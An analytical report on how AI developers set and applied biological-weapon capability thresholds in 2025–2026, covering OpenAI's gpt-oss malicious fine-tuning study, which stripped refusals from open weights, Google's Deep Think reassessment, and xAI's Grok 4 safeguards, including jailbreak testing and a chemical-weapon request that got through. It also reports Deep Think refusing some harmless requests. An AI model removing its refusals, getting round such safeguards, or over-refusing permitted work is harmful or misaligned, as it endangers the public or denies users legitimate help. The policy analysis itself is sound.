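OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to avoid a weakness of the older protocol questions, whose answers a model might find online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory, and they had to change several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question describes a mistake and the failed result, and the model must explain what went wrong in a short answer. OpenAI kept 52 protocols after other experts reviewed them.

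Twelve other experts provided the human baseline, which OpenAI set at their 80th percentile score of 36.4 percent, roughly what the third-best expert achieved. The low baseline suggests that the questions are hard even for experts. o3 scored below it in the results OpenAI published with gpt-oss two days earlier.

The experts answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI's researchers describe scoring models on the same 52 questions. If they did so for GPT-5, each question is worth almost 2 percentage points, and GPT-5 led o3 by about half a question. That difference is far too small to explain why GPT-5 needed stronger safeguards than o3.

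### Why o3 had no designation

In April, OpenAI wrote that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It had also described its models as "on the cusp" of High, and it used the same phrase in August for a model that it did designate as High.

The closest thing to a technical explanation comes from METR (2025), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI and reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on the one about faulty protocols. METR therefore thought this test might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

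This could explain why OpenAI did not treat o3 as High, but GPT-5 also scored below the experts on the protocol questions, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway. If that test was decisive in April, it no longer was by August.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed to count as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

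The mention of "available safeguards" matters because, under the second version of OpenAI's framework, the company is supposed to judge a model's capability first and its safeguards separately. If available safeguards also influence the capability decision, two equally capable models can receive different ratings because OpenAI was better prepared for one of them.

The best available explanation is probably that OpenAI's safeguards had changed more than its models had, which also fits ChatGPT Agent. By August, OpenAI had a full set of safeguards that it could apply to gpt-5-thinking. The argument from small steps, which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT Agent, would be harder to apply to gpt-5-thinking because it barely advanced beyond o3.

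This answer fits the dates and OpenAI's stated reason, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. It also implies that if OpenAI's doubts about GPT-5 justified stronger protection, users had been able to use o3, a similarly capable model, without the full protection since April.

### Why open weights change the burden of proof

OpenAI applies GPT-5's filters, monitoring and account bans on its own computers, so they don't cover gpt-oss, which people can download and run on their own machines. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single powerful graphics processor, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after the release, attackers could remove the models' refusals through further training, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

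An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 security was meant to keep thieves from getting the weights of its models. OpenAI can publish a safer version later, but it cannot make people delete the copies they have already downloaded.

A precautionary High designation would have different consequences for the two models. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It could apply those safeguards to GPT-5 and release it while still unsure about its capability. Most of them were not possible for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, so a High designation would probably have meant keeping its weights private.

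Wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold is also more serious when its weights are open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its model has crossed the threshold. If it hosts the model behind safeguards that stop 95 percent of serious attempts at misuse, the chance that any one attempt gets dangerous help is about 0.5 percent. With open weights and no working safeguards, the chance is 10 percent. To get back to 0.5 percent, the developer would have to be 99.5 percent sure that the model was below the threshold. A doubt that is tolerable for a hosted model may therefore be too large for an open one.

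Ordinary tests cannot show what a released model could do after an attacker changes it. OpenAI therefore tried to make such changes itself before the release and test the result.

### The worst-case study

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods, and kept the resulting models private.

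OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This step mainly confirmed that a capable attacker can undo refusal training.

Second, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as good as possible at biology. They trained it to search the web while it worked on biological questions, using public datasets, OpenAI's private ones and a new set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. They added the protocols because early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding protocol errors. They point out that putting such data together probably takes more expertise than a novice has, which makes the experiment a more demanding test of what novices could gain. In a similar experiment for cybersecurity, the training improved the results only slightly.

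OpenAI compared the biology model with o3 to see whether gpt-oss approached the High threshold. It also compared the model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers anything new.

On OpenAI's tests, the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It was good at answering long written questions about biological threats but fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High even with this training. The model also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

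In SecureBio's tests, the maliciously trained model did about as well as o3 on average across four question sets, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI added in the model card that SecureBio had found the model less reliable and thorough than o3 after a wider set of tasks and manual questioning. The evidence therefore puts worst-case gpt-oss level with o3 or slightly below it.

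The maliciously trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, with a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench, but it was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and close to all three competitors on the long written questions. The others had received no malicious training and took most tests without web browsing, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability attackers could already obtain, but would not advance it significantly.

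That conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found weaker. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI then cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not move the frontier much. This fairly described what attackers could download by August, but every developer can make the same argument in turn. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that open releases could reach the High threshold through such small steps, and they recommend considering a model's absolute level of risk as well as the risk it adds.

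### How hard OpenAI pushed the model

The study shows the capabilities OpenAI could elicit from gpt-oss, but a skilled attacker might elicit more. Wallace and colleagues say that their training datasets were fairly small, that they used simple tools, and that several models working together might do better. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The model may have had little more biological capability to elicit, or the biological training may not have been good enough to elicit it.

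An attacker might try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had left out of gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the original training data and cut several biological datasets by about half. To see how much this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without the cut, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. The reduction therefore seems to have provided little protection, but an attacker who trained the model on more biological text might not gain much quickly either.

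OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise an early draft. It received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked highly urgent. Their comments led to some of the study's better features, including the training on faulty protocols and a new protocol-troubleshooting test whose questions are not online.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent points settled. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR counted as only partly addressed.

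Another reviewer suggested that OpenAI stop using the protocol questions in its thresholds because they covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept them, saying that they measured something its other tests did not. Of the four tests OpenAI had used for o3, the protocol test was the only one on which the model had failed to match the experts, so dropping it would have removed an important reason for placing o3 and similar models below High. The new troubleshooting test strengthens OpenAI's position, since o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the experts on it.

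In its review, METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR noticed that a biology company with more money than the study's imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI had excluded that case from the study. It later decided that the study also covered gpt-oss-safeguard, its own versions of the models for classifying content. The reason it gave in their technical report was that it had trained them without any extra biological or cybersecurity data.

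### Whether the two decisions fit together

OpenAI cleared gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, which works only if o3 is itself safely below the High threshold. But GPT-5 was about as capable as o3, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI could not rule out High capability in GPT-5, it is hard to see how it could have done so for o3, or for a version of gpt-oss that performed about as well.

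The readiness argument offers a possible explanation for the opposite decisions. OpenAI could have believed that all three models were just below High and designated only GPT-5 because it planned to keep updating that model. It had no such reason to designate gpt-oss, since it could not update the copies people had downloaded or use them to practise running its safeguards. Because gpt-oss did worse on OpenAI's own tests and could not read images, it was also a little further from the threshold.

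But this defence requires OpenAI to have been fairly confident that GPT-5 was below High. In that case, OpenAI was mainly preparing, and "precautionary" is a somewhat misleading word for the designation. If OpenAI lacked that confidence, the case for the irreversible release of gpt-oss depends on a small difference in ability, measured by noisy tests. The worst-case study was a serious attempt to reduce that uncertainty, and more relevant than testing the released model alone, but it did not show a wide margin between gpt-oss and a model that OpenAI was treating as High.

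### The designation in 2026

OpenAI had said it lacked "definitive evidence" about both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. By March 2026, it was treating the High designation as the starting point for a new model rather than as an exception that needed explaining. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High, as it had treated GPT-5.2. The introduction and the start of the biology section omit the statement about definitive evidence, which had appeared in both places in GPT-5's card.

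OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialised biology model for qualified scientists. It had trained the model from GPT-5.5 and expected it to be better at useful biological work. OpenAI wrote that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" while remaining below Critical. This claim was based on test results, whereas OpenAI had previously said that it could not rule out the capability.

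OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card published on 6 August for two updated general models, reports that both exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests. The tests cover virology, faulty protocols, tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the last using questions OpenAI had introduced a year earlier. OpenAI gave these results as a new reason for continuing to "treat" the models as High, the wording it had used before.

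In April 2025, o3 also passed three of four tests, and OpenAI placed it below High. But the 2026 tests replace the long written questions, on which o3 did well, with TroubleshootingBench, on which it fell short. If the indicative thresholds are still the expert baselines, o3 would have passed only two of the four 2026 tests. The newer result is therefore somewhat stronger than o3's, despite the matching score.

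Outside testing also suggests that OpenAI's models had improved. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a candidate version of GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. A year earlier, SecureBio had found GPT-5 and o3 about equal.

By mid-2026, OpenAI had reported a model that met its High threshold in biology, at least by the tests it had chosen. The four tests behind the GPT-5.6 decision are still sets of questions, which cannot show that a novice with the model would complete the work. OpenAI uses them because it believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, but it presents this as a hypothesis.

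## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: a threshold not ruled out, then ruled out

Within a year, OpenAI reported a test result that supported its precautionary designation, whereas Google DeepMind reversed its own. In August 2025, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its capability threshold for CBRN weapons. By November, it had concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Google rewrote the threshold between those dates and did not explain which definition it had used to reach that conclusion.

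Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, it scored 34.8 percent, against 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google considered the differences between the two models exceptional and ran a full set of safety tests. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the company reported that the model had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold, the early-warning mark below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL itself. It released Deep Think with extra safeguards in the meantime and called this a precautionary approach. (Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a separate alert threshold for cybersecurity.)

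Google prepared a safety case for Deep Think before the launch, although its framework required one only for models that had reached a CCL. In practice, it followed the procedure for such a model. But unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in their own decisions, Google did not write that it was treating the model as though it had reached the threshold.

### What the tests found

Google used multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks: an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and a set of biology and chemistry questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Deep Think scored higher than the best previous Gemini model on all of them. These are rule-out evaluations, so the higher scores were less reassuring but did not show that the model could help anyone complete an attack.

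Google's specialists also graded longer written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but Google relied on outside testers for chemistry. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those earlier models gave to the same prompts, and sometimes more accurate. In some areas, they were precise and realistic enough that someone might be able to use them. But they did not consistently or completely take a user through all the bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attack depends on.

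The outside testers had only interim results by the launch. They found better planning than before and some specific technical help, along with occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

Google then had eight internal and seven external experts question the model about a few attack scenarios from beginning to end, chosen partly because earlier tests had suggested that the model might be useful there. It asked the experts how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google gave this assessment, combined with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for deciding that the model had reached the alert threshold.

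### How much fifteen estimates can support

Expert estimates have one clear advantage over the question sets: the experts could consider a whole project, including how the model's help at one stage would affect the next, while the questions only sample the knowledge involved. Nobody can run the real experiment, so someone eventually has to judge how much the model would help with a whole project.

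The estimates are hard to check because there have been so few attacks of this kind. Google acknowledged that its experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. If one expert puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20, and both think the model would double it, the first thinks the model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success and the second thinks it adds 5. Google published neither the estimates nor how far apart they were, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed on how much danger the model added or only that it would help an attacker.

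Help with "some parts" of a project also achieves little if an amateur has almost no chance of completing another step. Google stressed such obstacles in the card, noting that a real attacker would need restricted materials and tools and specialised skills.

Choosing scenarios where the model already looked strong probably raised the estimates. This seems right for an early warning, since an attacker would also look for the route where the model helps most, but it makes the estimates less useful for judging the typical attempt.

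The experts' judgement was therefore a reasonable basis for an alert. It could not settle whether the model had reached the CCL, and Google did not claim that the model had. The missing numbers became more of a problem in November, because nobody outside the company could see whether or how the experts' view had changed.

### The safeguards

Google restricted the model's answers through both the model itself and the systems around it, and limited how much each user could ask. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google expected an attacker to need the model's help many times over a long period.

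An automated system reviewed conversations after they took place and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. Anthropic's slower classifiers also reviewed conversations afterward. Google could disable the accounts of people it found seriously misusing the model. Its red teams kept looking for jailbreaks, including universal ones.

Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests. On Google's automated test of whether a model follows instructions while remaining safe, it did 9.9 percent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not say how much of this came from the CBRN safeguards.

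The company made no new promise to protect the model's weights from theft. It wrote that its protection of them was already in line with the second of RAND's five security levels, which its framework recommended for this CCL. Google DeepMind had explained in that framework that low-resourced actors were unlikely to be able to steal a model. But a more capable group could steal the weights and spread them, as critics of Anthropic and OpenAI had pointed out, and Google DeepMind had warned in the framework that a leak could be "highly damaging". Google also assessed its security against the level's general principles rather than RAND's list of concrete measures, which makes its claim harder to verify.

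### The safety case that Google kept internal

Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing an AI model will not significantly raise the risk of a mass-casualty attack. It then divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An AI developer might argue that an attacker would need hundreds of answers, that the filters would block most of them, and that the monitors would detect anyone who kept trying. A critic can then look for the weakest step. For example, if one jailbreak gets past both the filters and the monitors, the second and third claims both fail.

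Google based its safety case for Deep Think on the safeguards and the results of red-teaming, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Google defines a safety case as an "assessable" argument, but it did not publish this one, so only people it allowed to see the case could assess it. The model card did not include figures for how often the safeguards failed, how many jailbreaks the red teams had found, or how much risk Google thought remained. OpenAI had published safeguard failure rates for ChatGPT Agent two weeks earlier.

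Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven weeks after the launch, lists several considerations that Google allows in such a case. They include how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. Without the document setting out the case for Deep Think, outsiders cannot tell whether it depended on that argument.

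That spring, AI governance experts had already criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety tests, in apparent violation of promises made to the US government and at international meetings, Fortune reported. At least one expert called the six-page card that followed "meager". A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was inaccurate. The 20-page card for Deep Think covers testing in much more detail, but the argument for releasing the model depended on its safeguards, which the card mostly just describes.

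### A new definition in September

On 22 September 2025, Google replaced the CBRN threshold that it had been unable to rule out for Deep Think. The two definitions compare as follows:

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
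| What must follow | "A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Using no generative AI | Using no generative AI |
| Recommended security | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 |

The old definition concerned what a person becomes able to do, while the new one concerns expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical case, ten amateurs a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed. The model adds about one expected death a year if their chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, but 900 if it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Both increases could count as substantial under the old definition, but only the second looks like severe harm under the new one.

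The same model could therefore be over the old threshold and under the new one. The reverse is also possible in principle, because the new definition includes attackers with moderate resources and is not limited to help with scientific protocols.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance. In the old framework, Google had described its thresholds as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that it was unclear how closely they would correspond to real harm. Google left that passage out of the new version.

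There is a good argument for the change. People worry about biological weapons because of the deaths they could cause, so a threshold that a model can cross without making those deaths noticeably more likely may misdirect effort. But measurement is difficult. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google helped found, describes thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm as the most direct measure of risk, but hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. It describes thresholds based on specific threat scenarios as easier to connect to real harms, though realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

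Google's new definition uses both scenarios and expected harm, so it has the difficulties of both. Testers can at least partly measure whether a model helps with a protocol. To estimate expected harm, they must also judge how many people would try, how often they would fail for other reasons, and how many people would die if they succeeded. Google kept its scenarios private, which is understandable because they describe ways of attacking people. It also did not say how much expected harm counts as severe, although that figure would be much less sensitive.

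### The clearance in November

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which mainly concerns a newer model, gives the result for Deep Think. It states that Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It gives no further explanation. The word "confirmed" is slightly odd, because Google had not reached a conclusion in August.

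The company did not say when it had done the analysis, who had taken part, whether it had tested the model again, or which definition it had used. The next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, begins "Under the updated FSF" (Google's abbreviation for the framework), which could mean that Google judged Deep Think by the old definition. But Google also wrote in the report that its methods now assess expected harm more directly, and it may have used those methods for both models.

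The definition Google used affects how much new evidence it needed to clear the model. In August, the experts found substantial uplift in some parts of the process. Under the old definition, Google would have needed good reason to think that this uplift did not substantially increase a person's ability to carry out a whole attack. It could have obtained such evidence, for example from the outside testing still under way at launch. Under the new definition, the August findings alone might have been enough, if Google judged that the remaining obstacles kept the added expected harm low.

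By November, Google had new preliminary results about novices from a wet-lab trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google considered these results when assessing Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not connect the trial to the clearance of Deep Think, which the participants had not used. In July 2026, the only safety report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page was for Gemini 3 Pro.

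The clearance may well be correct, since Deep Think's answers had gaps and the outside testers had found similar weaknesses in earlier Gemini models. But Google described no evidence for the clearance in November, whereas in August it had at least described the kinds of evidence behind its doubt.

### How Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold

Google published much more about Gemini 3 Pro, which it judged below both the CCL and the alert threshold for CBRN. It ran most of the tests on a similar earlier version and made limited checks on the final one.

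Gemini 3 Pro was at least as strong as Deep Think on multiple-choice questions. It scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, with a notable improvement on questions about cloning DNA, and its score on SecureBio's virology test was not significantly different. If Google had relied on these benchmarks, it would have had no reason to consider Gemini 3 Pro less dangerous than Deep Think.

Specialists' judgements were more reassuring. Red-teamers compared the model's help at each stage of a scenario with what an attacker could find online, and found minimal uplift in all four CBRN areas. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was on the web. In the other three areas, the model mainly saved time in gathering public information. Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks thought the model might save trained users time, but it gave less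 trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. Other testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four grades.

These findings are real evidence, and they differ from the substantial uplift experts reported for parts of the process in August. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful for long, complicated plans than a model built to pursue several ideas at once. Google may also have changed its scenarios or experts between the two assessments, which would make the results harder to compare.

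The new standard also changed how Google interpreted the findings. In August, it had asked its experts about time saved as one of two measures of the model's help. In November, it acknowledged that Gemini 3 Pro saved time but judged this not enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google linked the result to the revised framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

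A third assessment makes it harder to explain the change by differences between the models. In February 2026, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own Deep Think mode, as described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The company's descriptions of the three models are:

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, February 2026 |
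|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Detailed, with some "potentially actionable" answers | "Accurate and occasionally actionable" | "Highly accurate and actionable" |
| Main weakness | Did not help consistently with every bottleneck | Too little novelty, completeness and detail | The same, at critical stages |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| CCL | Not ruled out at launch, later cleared | Not reached | Not reached |

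Google described the information in stronger terms each time, yet placed the later models further from the threshold. These descriptions are not measurements, and Google may not have chosen the adjectives with comparison in mind. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain without the change in September. Most likely, specialists did find important gaps in the newer models, and the new definition gave those gaps more weight. Google could show how much the gaps and the new definition each contributed by assessing one of these models against both definitions and publishing the results.

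Google kept CBRN safeguards on both newer models as a precaution, so users may have noticed little difference. But Google's obligations changed, because a model below the CCL counts as an acceptable risk under the framework and needs no safety case. If Google later weakened these safeguards, the rules for this threshold would therefore not require it to show that the weaker ones were good enough.

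### A name for the doubt, and a lower threshold

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google also named Deep Think's earlier status: "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google gives a model this designation, and applies safeguards accordingly, when the evidence does not rule out that the model has reached a CCL. This judgement includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of Google's tests and threat models.

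This comes close to Anthropic's promise to act as though a model has crossed a threshold. It also addresses the gap Google's February framework left for such models. However, Google did not add the category to the framework, and the word "accordingly" does not make clear whether such a model always needs a safety case.

The next revision, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026), introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant but not severe" harm. The CBRN level covers the same attackers and reference scenarios as the CCL, but at a smaller scale of harm. Before releasing a model that has reached this level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable, but it does not have to write a safety case.

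The tracked level restores some of the caution that the September definition may have removed. A model that gives an amateur real help, but not enough to threaten severe harm, again triggers formal consequences. Google has not said whether Deep Think would have reached this level.

Google also loosened the meaning of an alert. Version 3.1 allows the company to base an alert threshold on expert assessments as well as test results, which is roughly what it had done for Deep Think. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from the CCL, Google may move the threshold. That is sensible when the alert is too sensitive, but Google has to explain the change, or outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was fixing the threshold or moving it for convenience.

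The recommended security for models at the CBRN threshold rose to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

A member of the research organisation GovAI reviewed the revision in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and thought it an improvement overall, especially the tracked levels and the stronger security. But the reviewer criticised Google for not explaining how significant harm differs in practice from severe harm, the only distinction between the two CBRN levels. The reviewer also found that the framework still relied on internal judgement and did not specify when outside experts would take part, what they would see, or who could block a release. The same objections apply to the clearance of Deep Think, which depended on an internal analysis and possibly on an undefined standard of severity.

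Google has since begun to publish more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses that model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN. It also has a section on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks in chemistry and biology, for which the Deep Think model card gave no figures.

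## Developers that made no such designation in 2025

In mid-2025 several companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered models that were about as capable or not far behind, and most of them published much less about biological risk. In June, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had reported. Anthropic had described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were less comprehensive. Ho and Berg knew of no public information on whether xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had tested for biological risk at all.

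A missing designation meant different things at different companies. Meta tested Llama 4 and released it as a model below the company's threshold. xAI tested Grok 4, according to one of its advisers, but published no results for about six weeks after the launch. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral may have run tests privately, but outsiders had no way to know, so their silence was no evidence that their models were safe. Independent testers only partly filled this gap. Ho and Berg noted that these testers published infrequently and sometimes withheld the names of the models they tested.

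### Grok 4's biology scores

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. SecureBio tested it alongside GPT-5, and OpenAI published the results in GPT-5's system card. The figures are average percentages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Test | Grok 4 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 45.8 ± 2.8 | 46.0 ± 1.8 | – |
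| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 53.7 ± 3.2 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 51.7 ± 1.7 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 37.4 ± 4.1 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | – |

On the virology and pathogen questions, the gaps between the two models' scores were either smaller than the run-to-run variation in GPT-5's scores or only slightly larger than the variation in Grok 4's. Grok 4 did somewhat better on molecular biology and clearly worse on World-Class Biology, the hardest set. The card gives no score for Grok 4 on the virology questions with images. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High on much the same kind of evidence, and little in these scores justifies treating Grok 4 very differently.

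OpenAI published them on 7 August. A competitor had therefore released biology scores for Grok 4 about two weeks before xAI did.

### A launch without a safety report

xAI published no system card with Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which include being open about a model's capabilities and risk assessment. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards.

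Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended the designation of ChatGPT Agent, also criticised xAI for not publishing a card. According to Futurism, he contrasted the company with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, which usually publish one, and joked that even DeepSeek's easily manipulated R1 model sometimes required a jailbreak. Ho and Berg had found nothing from DeepSeek about biological tests, so a developer that publishes a card may still leave them out.

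Both critics worked for competitors, and Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had themselves released models before publishing the accompanying cards. xAI, however, did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

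xAI did add some protection soon after the launch. By 15 July, simple keyword filters were blocking certain chemical and biological queries, according to an update to *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an outside tester.

### What xAI published in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, described the model's biology capabilities as "expert-level" and named them the area of highest concern. xAI tested the model without safeguards. On text-only virology questions, the version for business customers scored 60 percent and the consumer version 71 percent, against an expert average of 22.1 percent. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the business version scored 47 percent and the consumer version 44 percent, against 38.4 percent for experts.

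The virology scores are much higher than the 45.8 percent SecureBio had measured. xAI did not explain the difference, which may come from prompts, tools or scoring. All of these scores are well above the expert average xAI cited.

xAI did not present these results as a reason for doubt about whether Grok 4 had crossed a line. It wrote that a high score meant greater capability to enable weapons development, but "not necessarily increased risk", and judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low once it had added safeguards. The main one for biology was a set of narrow filters on all its products. They were meant to block detailed help with five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, which xAI had identified with SecureBio, RAND and other outside experts.

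xAI made no designation because its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set no level of biological capability at which stronger safeguards became compulsory. To release a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. This condition applied however capable the model was, so xAI did not need to decide whether Grok 4 was dangerous.

xAI had come closer to setting a capability threshold in February. Its *RMF Draft* (2025) gave 15 percent as an example of a possible limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the company said it would choose the real limits later. Grok 4 scored at least three times that, by both SecureBio's measurement and xAI's own. The comparison may be unfair, because xAI did not make clear whether the limit would apply to a model's underlying ability or to its answers with safeguards on. The August framework contained no such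 limit.

The first version of the model card also reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute and said that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon. xAI added that the risk was similar to that of other leading models. xAI removed the passage on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the date on the card, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* preserved it.

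The deleted passage expressed roughly the same doubt that had led Anthropic and OpenAI to make their designations. If xAI summarised the institute's results correctly, they also suggest that this doubt applied to leading models in general, however their developers had classified them. Stein-Perlman therefore counted xAI as one of four companies that now said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. xAI differed from the others mostly in how it dealt with that possibility.

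### How good xAI's safeguards were

xAI reported that Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in its test set, and at most 1 percent when the testers added a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch doubted these figures, because after xAI had published them the model still complied with a direct request about a chemical weapon. xAI blocked that request some days later. The test set may have consisted mainly of questions that openly stated a wish to do harm.

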